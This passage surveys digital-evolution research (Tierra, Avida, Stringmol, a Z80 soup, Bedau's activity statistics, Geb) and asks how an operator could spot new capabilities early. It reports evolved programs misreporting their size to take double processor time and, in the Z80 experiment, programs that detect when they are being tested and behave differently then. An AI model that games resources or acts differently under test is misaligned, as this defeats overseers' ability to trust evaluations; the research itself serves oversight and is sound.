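The ancestor copies itself in a loop. Each pass copies one instruction, reduces the count of those remaining and moves the source and destination addresses forward. The program then checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the top, which takes time without copying anything. The evolved program does the copying work three times before it jumps back. It needs 18 processor steps to copy three instructions, or six per instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten.

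It had also acquired a second trick, which an operator would probably find more worrying. In this run, each program received processor time in proportion to the memory it had reserved. The evolved program was 36 instructions long but doubled that number before reserving memory, so it got memory for 72 instructions and twice the processor time it otherwise would have. It needed extra steps to correct for the false number, which slowed its copying slightly, but the added processor time more than made up for this.

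Ray gives no date for the first appearance of either trick, so the detection lag could have been up to 15 billion instructions, about fifteen times the length of the sequence from ancestor to cheaters. The software was evidently keeping a catalog, because the program's name, 72etq, marks it as the 3,215th genotype the software had labeled in its size class. But a catalog entry alone did not show that the program was taking a double share.

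### Did the design make parasites inevitable?

Taylor (1999), in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, objected that people had read too much into Tierra's parasites. He argued that the parasites depended on specific features of the design and that a single mutation of the ancestor was enough to produce one. Ray's paper describes that mutation, but Taylor noted that most later accounts left it out. In a later chapter, *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor wrote that such phenomena emerged "only because it was very easy for evolution to discover them".

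The Tierra parasite needs a label search that runs past a program's boundary, and permission to run other programs' code. It also needs the copying routine's label to differ from the end marker by one bit and to come before it, which is an accident of layout. If the labels had differed by two bits, or the routine had come earlier in the program, that particular bit flip would not have produced a parasite.

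A rough calculation from the mutation rates gives the same answer. At one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, an 80-instruction program acquires an error about once in 12 to 31 copies. The program contains 400 bits, so the one that matters should flip about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies. Each copy takes a little over 800 instructions to make, so the expected wait is roughly 4 to 10 million instructions. Random flips elsewhere in memory shorten it. The result is close to the few million that Ray observed.

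The objection about a single mutation does not apply to the later strategies, which were harder to reach. The successful 51-instruction parasite had seven new instructions, and the social programs had reorganized their labels. But these strategies also relied on running other programs' code, so the objection that they depended on the design still applies.

Taylor built a related system, Cosmos, in which programs normally could not read their neighbors' code. He then enabled a more complicated way of reading it, under which no single mutation of the ancestor would produce a working parasite. No parasites appeared in nine runs. This fits his argument but is weak evidence for it, because the new mechanism also disrupted ordinary copying. Programs identical to the ancestor averaged 0.277 faulty offspring each, compared with 0.010 in standard runs, and no adaptive improvements of any kind followed.

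Taylor was disputing the claim that we can learn something general about biology from Tierra. His objection is weaker against calling the parasites unplanned, since Ray had written the ancestor to debug the software and gave no thought to how far apart its labels were. For an operator, easily reached abilities are also the ones most worth looking for in advance. The ancestor has only 400 single-bit mutants, and running each beside a normal program would have revealed the parasite before the experiment began.

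### Parasites that made replicators slower

Parasites also appeared in Stringmol, where programs called strings copy one another instead of themselves. When two strings attach, one runs as a program and copies the other. A string that loses its copying code but keeps the site where others attach is a parasite, because others copy it and it cannot copy them. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, ran the system 20 times on a grid. Parasites arose almost immediately, and 12 of the populations died out. The other eight survived for the full two million time steps.

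Parasites could thus evolve easily in Stringmol too, though for a different reason than in Tierra. Both designs let a program use another's ability to copy without any check that it could copy too.

The surviving replicators got shorter at first, but the time they took to copy hardly fell. Hickinbotham and colleagues could not explain this from population counts and averages, so they followed the common strings instruction by instruction. In the run they describe most fully, replicators had begun to overwrite themselves with their own code before copying their partner. This overwriting wastes time and changes nothing apart from occasional mutations.

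The waste is useful because parasites have to wait too. Suppose copying takes one step per instruction, and a replicator has 60 instructions and a parasite has 20. The parasite gets copied in a third of the time. If the replicator first spends 60 steps rewriting itself, the times become 120 and 80, and the parasite's advantage is much smaller.

Soon afterward, replicators evolved a way to test their partners. Before copying, a replicator passed control to the other string, which had to contain an instruction that passed it back, as another replicator would. A parasite without this instruction was not copied and stayed stuck in a useless reaction for 218 time steps, during which it could not exploit other replicators.

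New parasites overcame the test, usually because they were damaged replicators that had inherited the instruction needed to pass it. This differs from Tierra, where the parasite that defeated immunity descended from an earlier parasite. The replicators then evolved further checks, and by 1.5 million time steps only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. With so few parasites left, the checks took time and brought little benefit, so the replicators became simpler again and the parasites returned.

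## When complex functions appear: Avida and later experiments

Tierra's first parasite differed from the ancestor by a single bit. But many abilities need dozens of instructions that are useful only together, and random change has to assemble them piece by piece. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) traced every mutation that led to one such ability in Avida, the system in which Adami and LaBar later searched for replicators.

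### Nine functions and their rewards

An Avida organism is a loop of instructions, drawn from a set of 26, with its own virtual processor. The ancestral organism had 50 instructions. Fifteen copied the program and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for mutations to add something. Each population began as 3,600 copies of this ancestor on a grid. An offspring landed on its parent's cell or one of the eight around it and replaced whatever was there. Copying the ancestor produced a little over 0.2 mutations on average.

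Organisms in Avida can earn extra processor time by reading in 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of one of nine logic functions. Their programming language has a single logic instruction, nand, which compares two bits and returns 0 only if both are 1. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, nand gives 0111. Organisms have to build every other function out of nand. The hardest of the nine is EQU ("equals"), which returns 1 wherever the two bits match and so gives 1001 for the same inputs.

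The reward for a function depended on the smallest number of nand operations that can produce it:

| Fewest nand operations | Functions | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

An organism could collect each reward once in its life, and the rewards for different functions were multiplied together. An organism that performed all nine functions earned processor time about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

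### The path to EQU

Of 50 populations that started out identical, 23 evolved EQU in runs of about 16,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent in each and counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, although in principle 16 mutations could have been enough.

The first organism to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation in 19 populations and by two in the other four. To find out how many instructions EQU relied on, the researchers replaced each instruction in turn with one that did nothing and checked whether the organism could still perform EQU. The median organism needed 28 instructions. This method gives only a minimum, because a program with a spare copy of some part keeps working when it loses either one. One organism seemed to need only 17 instructions, fewer than the handwritten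 program, but the researchers found that it had spare parts.

In one population examined in more detail, EQU appeared at step 111, a little over a quarter of the way through the run, in an organism of 60 instructions. The organism needed 35 of these to perform EQU, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. Mutations since the ancestor had introduced 27 of the 35, and 26 of those were in place before any organism on the line had performed EQU.

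The mutation at step 110 destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness, or expected rate of reproduction, by more than half. Only two organisms had that genotype, but the next step on the line of descent produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or had followed it by chance, the researchers reversed the mutation in the organism that could perform EQU, and the organism lost that ability. In five of the 23 populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

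*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) tested whether harmful mutations matter more generally by comparing ordinary digital populations with ones in which harmful mutations were not allowed. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations led to improvements that the restricted populations could not reach.

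### What the score showed

In the detailed case, the line that led to EQU took 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the 45 helpful steps introduced a logic function that the parent lacked. An observer who followed only fitness would therefore have seen part of the preparation for EQU, as simpler functions arrived, but could not have told that it was preparation for anything. The last change in fitness before EQU appeared was a sharp drop. Then the organism gained EQU and lost AND as a side effect, changes that together multiply processor time by eight according to the reward table.

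Counting the simpler functions that organisms could perform would have given only a rough warning that EQU was about to appear. Across the 23 populations, the parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could perform between four and all eight of the simpler functions.

Lenski and colleagues found no simpler function that always appeared before EQU and could therefore serve as an alarm. Each simpler function was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. They also set up 36 environments, each of which withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. That is 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when every function was rewarded, a difference that could be due to chance.

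By contrast, none of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it. They tried more genotypes than populations with all nine rewards, about 21 million on average compared with 12 million, because their smaller genomes reproduced faster. But they lacked the intermediate rewards that would have preserved the parts needed for EQU.

The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the ingredients of the function they wanted to see. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, because complex features arise from simpler ones that are already useful. That is a good answer for biology, but it is less helpful to someone watching a population whose rewards nobody designed, because they usually won't know which simple abilities are rewarded or what those abilities could combine into.

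Rewards also determine whether a new ability lasts. The mutation that completed EQU usually broke something else, and in 20 of the 23 populations it would have been harmful on balance if EQU had not been rewarded. Without the reward, EQU would probably have appeared occasionally and then been lost, which would not count as capability growth.

Avida checks organisms' outputs against a list of rewarded functions while the organisms run, so it can register EQU as soon as it first appears. But if an organism computed a function that wasn't on the list, it would earn nothing and the check would not register it.

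### Replaying evolution from saved ancestors

A complete family tree shows which mutations an ability uses, but not when the ability became likely. Some of those mutations may have been bound to happen, while another may have made a previously unlikely ability much more likely to evolve. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a replay experiment, in which they start many new populations from a saved ancestor and count how many evolve the ability. The fraction that do estimates the ancestor's potentiation, the probability that the ability will evolve from that starting point. Repeating this for ancestors further along the lineage shows where the probability rose.

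Biologists devised this type of replay to explain an unexpected change in bacteria, which Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) describe in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. Since 1988, Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* growing on a limited supply of glucose and has frozen samples every 500 generations. The growth medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on the citrate, and its cell numbers rose severalfold. None of the other 11 had done so after 65,000 generations.

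The cause might have been one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the ability easier to evolve. Blount and his coworkers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed their evolution thousands of times. The ability came back only in populations that started from generation 20,000 or later, and rarely even then, which suggested that earlier mutations had helped. *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (Ferguson, 2024) reports that in one set of replays, the ability evolved in none of 30 populations from generation 31,500 and in 4 of 30 from generation 32,000.

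The benefit of using citrate fell and then rose again as the bacteria evolved. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that using citrate would have been slightly beneficial to the original ancestor. But mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading at the time, and a rare citrate user could not have competed with the bacteria that carried them. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful for a while. Later changes made it mildly useful again, and by then competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* describes one of these later changes, which helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a different food, and helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction.

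An observer could easily have missed the first appearance of citrate use. The ability spread widely only after further mutations had refined it, and that spread caused the conspicuous rise in cell numbers.

### Finding the decisive mutation

Replays are much easier to run in software, where researchers can test every step of a lineage. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) studied Avida organisms that had to follow a path by reading a number at each point and moving forward, left or right. The numbers that meant left and right were random and different for each organism, so no genome could contain them and each organism had to learn them during its life.

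Learning evolved in 16 of 200 populations. The researchers chose four of these lineages, mostly the shortest, and started 50 new populations from every fiftieth ancestor. They then replayed every step in the stretch where the odds of evolving learning had risen most.

In each lineage, one step raised the probability of learning by 36 to 64 percentage points, and learning appeared 8 to 91 steps later. Two of the four steps had no immediate effect on fitness, one was helpful and one was harmful. The harmful step raised the probability of learning the most, although it temporarily destroyed the limited form of learning the organism already had.

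In one lineage, the odds of learning evolving passed 50 percent at step 432 but fell to 20 percent by step 480, apparently because mutations broke up code that was not yet in use but would have helped. Step 484 then raised the odds to 92 percent, and learning appeared at step 537.

With Tierra, testing every single-bit variant of the ancestor would have revealed the parasite in advance. Ferguson and Ofria extended this idea to the variants within two mutations of an organism, about 56 million for one genotype. In one lineage, the number of variants that could learn rose from under 800 to over 100,000 at the decisive step, which would have been a clear warning. In another lineage, no variants could learn before or after the decisive step, and in the lineage where the likelihood of evolving learning increased most, the number of such variants fell. Searching close to the present population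 can therefore miss an ability that has already become likely to evolve.

Ferguson repeated the work on a larger scale with a harder version of the task, in which learning evolved in only 50 of 4,000 populations. All 50 lineages had a step that raised the probability of evolving learning by 20 to 88 percentage points, with an average of 42. The smallest of these increases may be partly luck, because each estimate comes from only 50 replays. When the true probability is near one half, the largest of about fifty differences between such estimates can reach 20 points by chance, but chance cannot explain increases of 60 or 80 points.

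Ferguson then looked for a sign that would have identified these steps as they happened, and found none. The decisive step had no effect on the organism's fitness in 15 of the 50 lineages, and an effect too small to detect statistically in 13 more. It improved fitness in 21 and slightly reduced it in one. The organism's general strategy stayed the same in 43 of the 50.

A lineage can have a high chance of evolving an ability and still never evolve it. Ferguson also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning, and one had at some point reached a 46 percent chance of evolving it. Even an observer who knew the exact odds would have raised some false alarms.

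The results of a replay also depend on what the researchers saved. Escondo and Ferguson, in *Summarizing Populations*, ran more than 170 million replays in a simple system where organisms are strings of 20 bits. They used copies of the whole population as the standard and compared other ways of choosing a starting point:

- Starting from the direct ancestors of the eventual winners, as Ferguson and Ofria did, gave odds that were too high. It fills the new population with a genotype that may have been a single individual at the time.
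- Starting from the most common genotype gave odds that were too low, and often showed an increase late, because the important variant was still rare.
- Random samples came out slightly low on average. Samples of 1 percent of the population varied widely, and even samples of 10 percent were occasionally far off.

The jumps in the Avida studies are therefore probably somewhat smaller than they appear. Anyone who wanted to replay saved versions of AI agents would also have to choose which versions to keep, and keeping only the most widely used one would be the worst way to catch a change early.

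### Adding tasks to a soup of random code

Avida's organisms can copy themselves from the start. Cicala and colleagues removed this advantage in their July 2026 Z80 microprocessor experiment, where both copying and problem-solving had to arise from random bytes.

The experiment used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 separate grids called niches. The programs in each niche had to calculate that niche's own polynomial, such as 2*n* or *n*³ + *n*² + *n*. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder tasks require loops that add repeatedly.

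Before a program could run alongside another, the software tested it on three input values. Programs that passed then ran alongside another at least 70 percent of the time, and those that failed did so 30 percent of the time. Passing the test did not copy a program, so if it solved its task but could not copy itself, another program would sooner or later overwrite it.

Both this system and Avida reward tasks that researchers chose in advance, so they can show when rewarded complexity arises but not what a population would develop without rewards.

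Cicala and colleagues counted a task as solved once at least 10 percent of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 possible inputs. The number of solved tasks first fell and then rose. The early copiers filled the whole program with a long chain of paired instructions, each of which copied two bytes. As these copiers spread, they erased programs that could solve tasks. As in the earlier Z80 soups, a copier built on the chip's block-copy command later took over. It needed as few as four bytes, which left 28 for calculation, and its rise always came before the growth in solved tasks.

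Someone watching only the task scores would have seen a decline while the population was acquiring the ability to copy, which any solution needed in order to spread. The change that made later progress possible could be seen in the programs' code well before it showed in their scores.

The compact copier took longer to win when the researchers removed the tasks. They then disabled the block-copy command and its close relatives, except for one that copies a single byte. With tasks in place, populations still consistently came to copy whole programs by building a loop around that command, but this took much longer. Without tasks, the change was incomplete even after ten million epochs.

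### Programs that could tell when they were being tested

The researchers imposed a penalty of varying size on programs that passed the test, which interacted slightly less often the more processor steps they had used. Many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs stopped early only during the test and kept running when they met another program, because they needed that time to copy themselves. This result bears directly on how far an observer can trust a test.

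They could do this because the software put the input value in one of the processor's registers during the test and put zero there during interactions. Any number above zero therefore meant a test, although the test input was also zero one time in 16. Programs evolved that checked the register and acted accordingly, and they became more common as the penalty grew.

The researchers had not set out to produce this ability, and nothing in the programs resembles an intention to deceive. The programs benefited from saving steps during the test, and the register happened to reveal whether they were being tested. But a tester who measured the programs only during the test would have misjudged how they behaved the rest of the time.

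### Sparse exchange between niches

The niches were only partly sealed. In the standard runs, a program's partner was a neighbor 95 percent of the time and a random program from the whole population the other 5 percent. Cicala and colleagues varied the share of random partners. With none, the programs solved nothing harder than straight-line functions such as 2*n*. With 5 percent, they solved many more tasks, including cubic ones. With 50 percent, they did worse on the harder tasks than with 5 percent.

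To test whether the isolated populations were simply too small, the researchers gave each task its own population as large as all 32 niches combined. These larger populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers did not help either, probably because a program whose output is nearly right may need completely different code to be exactly right. Like the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU, these populations had no useful intermediate steps toward the target task.

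In the soups of random code, contact between programs mainly affected how fast a new type took over, but in this experiment it also affected which abilities could arise. A group that has made no progress in isolation may therefore start to advance after a little contact with groups working on other problems, and tests of the isolated group would not predict this.

More contact does not always help, and neither does requiring programs to evolve their own means of copying. Populations solved more of the hard tasks when the software copied programs automatically, because the whole program was then available for calculation. Populations that had to evolve copying reached the same solutions by more varied routes, which are harder to predict.

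To see how solutions spread, the researchers labeled each lineage with the last solved niche that had contributed material to it. The label does not prove that the useful code came from that niche, because a lineage can pass through a niche and later solve its own task by other means. But the labels pointed to particular intermediate tasks, and the researchers tested whether these were real stepping stones by setting tasks to the whole population in a fixed order. An obvious sequence that began with *n*, *n*² and *n*³ worked poorly. The researchers then tried a sequence drawn from the labels in the combined family histories of 2,000 runs. It began with 2*n*, *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n*, and did markedly better on the quadratic and cubic tasks.

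## Measuring whether a population keeps producing useful novelty

The tests for self-copying and for EQU worked because somebody had decided beforehand what to look for. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard wanted a measure for populations in which nobody knows what will evolve. In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (1992), they considered how an observer could tell whether a system was evolving at all. Their method relies on persistence. A new gene that helps its carriers tends to stay in the population, while a useless one usually disappears, so an observer can look for new things that last without knowing what any of them does.

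### Counting how long things last

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) describes a simple version that works for very different systems. The observer first chooses the units whose survival to record, called components, which can be genes, whole genotypes or, in the fossil record, families of related species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists. A gene that passes through a thousand generations keeps the same counter throughout.

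The counter's value is the component's activity, written *aᵢ(t)* for component *i* at time *t*. When a component dies out, its activity becomes zero. Three statistics then describe the population at time *t*:

- Diversity, *D(t)* = the number of components that exist at time *t*
- Mean activity = the sum of all *aᵢ(t)*, divided by *D(t)*
- New activity = the sum of those *aᵢ(t)* that lie between *a₀* and *a₁*, divided by *D(t)*

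The lower limit *a₀* is roughly the age at which a component's survival starts to be evidence that it is useful. The upper limit *a₁* is a little higher, so a component contributes to new activity only while its age is between the two limits.

Suppose a population contains three genotypes over five time steps. A exists throughout, B exists only in steps 2 and 3, and C exists from step 3 onward. Suppose also that *a₀* and *a₁* are both 3, so a genotype counts as new when its activity is exactly 3.

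| Time step | Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

A reaches 3 at step 3, when three genotypes exist, so new activity is 3 divided by 3. B dies out too early to contribute. C appears at step 3 but contributes only at step 5. The method always has a delay like this, because a component must last for some time before its survival is evidence of anything. Mean activity rises even at step 4, when no genotype appears or reaches the threshold, because A and C are getting older.

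### The shadow population

Useless components sometimes last a long time by luck, so the observer needs to know how long they would last by luck alone. Bedau and colleagues estimated this with a shadow population, a comparison run with the same turnover but random selection. They built one for Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate as they compete for resources.

Creatures in Echo's shadow only come into existence, sometimes reproduce, and disappear. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, the software picks a random shadow creature to reproduce. The offspring inherits its parent's genotype unless it mutates, which happens at the same rate as in Echo. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, a random shadow creature dies too. Genotypes in the shadow therefore spread or die out by chance, regardless of whether they are useful or harmful.

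The researchers then compare how common each activity value is in the two populations. Low values make up a larger share in the shadow, and high values a larger share in the real run. The two distributions cross at the value that is equally likely to have come from either population, and they set *a₀* slightly below this value and *a₁* slightly above it. In one Echo run of five million time steps, the distributions crossed at 210,000, and the limits were 170,000 and 250,000. In the example with three genotypes, a threshold of 3 would be reasonable if genotypes in the shadow mostly died out after one or two steps.

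Bedau and colleagues also subtract the shadow's activity from the real population's. When they turned off mutation in Echo, only one genotype was left, and its counter went up by one at every step. Mean activity therefore grew without limit in a population that had stopped evolving. The shadow's mean activity grew in the same way, so the difference was zero.

Each system normally needs its own shadow, which takes work to write. Rechtsteiner and Bedau proposed using a simple, general model of random evolution instead, and compared it with a shadow written for one system.

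### Three classes of long-term behavior

Bedau and colleagues sort evolving systems into three classes according to how the statistics behave over a long run:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

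A system also belongs in class 3 if its new activity stays positive and its mean activity is unbounded, whether or not its diversity is bounded. Bedau and colleagues had never seen this happen. In every version of class 3, total activity keeps growing while new components keep proving useful. Bedau later changed the numbering, and *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* refers to the unbounded class as class 4.

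A quantity is "unbounded" here only if the highest value it has reached, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink toward zero. A quantity that grows with the logarithm of time never stops growing, but grows too slowly to count as unbounded. In practice, researchers judge whether the curve was still climbing steadily when the run ended.

The fossil record fell into class 3. Bedau and colleagues used one catalog of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity kept rising in both, despite mass extinctions. They used no shadow, reasoning that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before it left any fossils. They acknowledged that having more recent fossils than old ones to study could exaggerate the growth in diversity.

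*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems and in the Biosphere* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) compared the fossil record with two artificial systems, Evita and Packard's Bugs. Evita is a system of self-copying programs similar to Tierra, and Bugs is a system of agents that live on a grid. Total activity showed a lasting upward trend in the fossil record but not in Evita or Bugs.

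Echo also fell short of class 3 at every setting the researchers tried. It reached class 2 when agents interacted often and paid a fairly high tax on their resources, but stayed in class 1 when they seldom interacted and the tax was low. It also stayed in class 1 at very high mutation rates, because almost every offspring had a new genotype and no useful one lasted long enough to spread. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system at the time belonged to class 3, and considered building one among the field's highest priorities.

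### Geb passes the test

Alastair Channon reported in *Passing the ALife test* (2001) that his system, Geb, had passed this test. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid that holds at most 400 agents. Each agent has a small neural network that grows according to rules in its genes and receives signals from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can mate with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn left, turn right or move forward. There is no scoring rule, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and the others do.

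The first dominant agents in every run turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate. They used signals from one another to keep moving. Rebels later evolved to sense these signals, turn toward the circling agents and attack them.

For components, Channon used the genetic rules that an agent needs to grow its network. He ran Geb 20 times and recorded the surviving components every 1,000 time steps. The typical run he describes lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. New activity stayed positive and mean activity kept growing, so Geb belonged in class 3 even though its small world limited diversity. Three runs failed. In two, the population nearly died out, and in the third, the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

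He then found two weaknesses in the test that Geb had just passed. One was that the shadow drifts away from the population it is meant to represent. After millions of steps of random selection, the shadow's genes are very different from the real population's, so how long they last is a poor guide to how long the real population's genes would last by chance.

The other problem was the use of mean activity. If diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out can make the mean grow forever, as genotype A would in the example if it survived while everything else died young. Channon therefore proposed using the median, which depends on typical components. With the old kind of shadow, however, median activity grew in both the real and the shadow populations, and he could not draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

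### Resetting the shadow

Channon (2003) revised the method to address both problems, and Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) explains it in full. After every record, the software replaces the shadow with an exact copy of the real population. The two then run separately until the next record, one under natural selection and the other under random selection, and the software compares which components survived:

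change in a component's counter = (1 if it exists in the real population, otherwise 0) − (1 if it exists in the shadow, otherwise 0)

The counter goes up by one if the component survives only in the real population and down by one if it survives only in the shadow. If the component survives in both, the counter does not change, because random selection would have preserved the component anyway. Once a component has spread through the whole population and is no longer at risk, its counter stops rising.

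The revised method also needs a new threshold. If a component has no effect on survival, its counter is as likely to drift down as up, so the lowest value any counter reaches is a rough estimate of how far chance can move one. Channon uses that value with its sign reversed as the threshold. In Geb, no counter fell as low as −30, so he set the threshold at 30 for every run. A counter can gain at most one point per record, and the records were 1,000 steps apart, so a useful new component took at least 30,000 time steps to qualify.

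Geb passed again, and this time median activity also grew. Of 20 new runs, three nearly died out and two stagnated. Channon blamed the small populations for these failures. He concluded that there was "reason to believe" that Geb's evolution was unbounded, and that only tests of more systems could make this certain.

According to Channon, Stout and Spector tried to fool the revised test with systems that were clearly not lifelike. They tested populations with only random drift, with a fixed goal, and with a goal that changed at regular intervals, but none reached class 3. They found that with simple goals, a population could keep producing new components or keep its old ones, but not both.

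### A procedure in five steps

By 2019, researchers had merged several kinds of open-ended evolution into one category, the "ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions". In 2024, Channon published *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, which tests for this category in five steps:

1. Calculate total activity without a shadow, and stop if it is bounded.
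2. Add a shadow that resets after every record, and recalculate the statistics.
3. Check that new activity stays positive and that total and median activity are unbounded.
4. Check that diversity and complexity reach higher ceilings each time the researcher enlarges the world or its population.
5. Measure how fast those ceilings rise.

The first step takes few resources and eliminates most candidates. Apart from life on Earth, only Geb and an artificial ecosystem by Pichler had passed it by then, and only Geb had passed the third step. Geb did poorly in the fifth step because its complexity grew only with the logarithm of its size. Channon calculated that a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents would raise the maximum to about 53 active genes per agent, compared with about 20,000 protein-coding genes in a small worm.

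The procedure counts an entity as interesting and new if it contains a component that has recently crossed the threshold. Channon acknowledges that this leaves out anything interesting that gives its owner no advantage. The MODES measures, covered in the next section, use a simpler filter for persistence instead of a shadow. Channon objects that this filter cannot separate components that last because they are useful from those that last by chance.

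### ToLSim

*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, March 2026) applied the first three steps to ToLSim (Tree of Life Simulation). Random agents keep appearing in the middle of a grid. Most die without offspring, but some clone themselves, and their descendants soon fill the grid. Agents inherit traits such as speed, maximum lifespan and the ability to sense particular kinds of prey, and they get energy by eating one another.

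De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value of a trait as a component, so a speed of 3 was one component and a speed of 4 another. They ran the simulation 20 times for two million time steps and judged the curves by eye. Total activity appeared unbounded in eight runs and bounded in four, and the other eight were unclear.

None of the runs passed the third step. New activity was zero most of the time, and total and median activity fell below zero once the researchers accounted for the shadow. A negative counter means a trait value survived more often under random selection than under natural selection. Eight runs had looked promising only because the first step does not separate useful persistence from luck.

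The result does not prove that ToLSim's evolution has stopped. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that ToLSim might pass the test if they counted individuals or species instead of trait values, or changed the settings. The threshold may also be part of the problem. It depends on the lowest counter, so it rises when counters fall far below zero, and then very few components can reach it.

### Why most digital populations stop

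ToLSim's failure is typical. Taylor and colleagues report that every Tierra run eventually reached a state in which new variants still appeared but made no difference to survival. Cosmos, which is Taylor's own system, and Evita behaved similarly. Some systems are partial exceptions. Pichler's ecosystem passed the original test, but Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to run the revised test on it. Channon and colleagues describe Genelife, a grid of cells with evolving rules, in which new activity stayed positive under several settings, but that meets only one of the conditions for class 3.

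Researchers disagree about why populations stagnate. Some blame limited interactions. Taylor pointed out that agents in many models compete at a game whose rules the researcher has fixed, and cannot develop a new one. Geb doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since its agents have only five actions. However, they also respond to signals from other agents' networks, and these signals change as the networks evolve.

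Others blame an environment that offers too little to exploit. At York, Steen Rasmussen described simulations of a simple artificial cell that could evolve only a faster metabolism, and argued that such systems need richer surroundings. He warned that adding complexity carelessly would produce "black tar" rather than anything interesting. Similarly, Maley argues in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* that after the first parasites appeared in Tierra, most new types of program replaced older ones instead of finding an unused resource, so the population kept changing without becoming more diverse.

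A third group suspects that the experiments are too small and too short. Nathaniel Virgo suggested at York that open-ended evolution might need only larger populations, more possible designs, weaker selection and more computing time. Some participants thought researchers should assume a system is open-ended until they find a reason it isn't. Others believed an important mechanism was still missing, especially for major transitions, in which separate organisms combine into a new kind of organism, as single cells did when they formed animals.

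These explanations overlap, because a small world also limits how many kinds of organism can interact. But size alone doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation. Geb's complexity barely changes with size, and in the Z80 experiment, large populations working on a single task did worse than smaller ones that occasionally exchanged programs across many tasks. The Z80 result supports the explanation that a varied environment matters, but one experiment with tasks chosen by researchers is not conclusive.

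Stagnation also gives an operator limited reassurance. Tierra produced parasites, immunity and cheating before its runs settled down. The finding of stagnation applies to self-contained systems, which receive nothing new from outside once they start. Researchers treat the economy and human technology separately because people keep adding to them, and Channon and colleagues regard human culture as an apparent real-world case of open-ended evolution. AI agents whose users keep giving them new tasks and tools are not self-contained either.

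### The choice of components

The most serious objection to activity statistics is that their results depend on what the observer counts. Bedau and colleagues accept that a system could belong to one class when the components are genes and to another when they are traits.

In Geb, Channon first counted complete genetic rules, but parts of a rule could often mutate without affecting the agent. Each such mutation made the rule count as a new component, with its counter starting from zero, so a rule that was still useful could seem to have disappeared. He therefore counted only the parts of each rule where a mutation was likely to affect the agent, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Scripts that AI agents copy and edit would present a similar difficulty.

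A more basic problem is that the observer must choose the components before knowing what will evolve. At York, David Ackley argued that this makes major transitions impossible to detect, because the unit that matters after a transition did not exist when the observer chose the components. He suggested modeling something closer to physics and chemistry, and using a statistical method to find the patterns that hold together and move as units.

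Bedau and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that an important change at one level usually affects the levels below it. For example, an observer who counted only types of cell would still see a burst of activity when multicellular life arose. The observer would then know that something had happened, but would still have to find out what it was.

### Useful things that do not last

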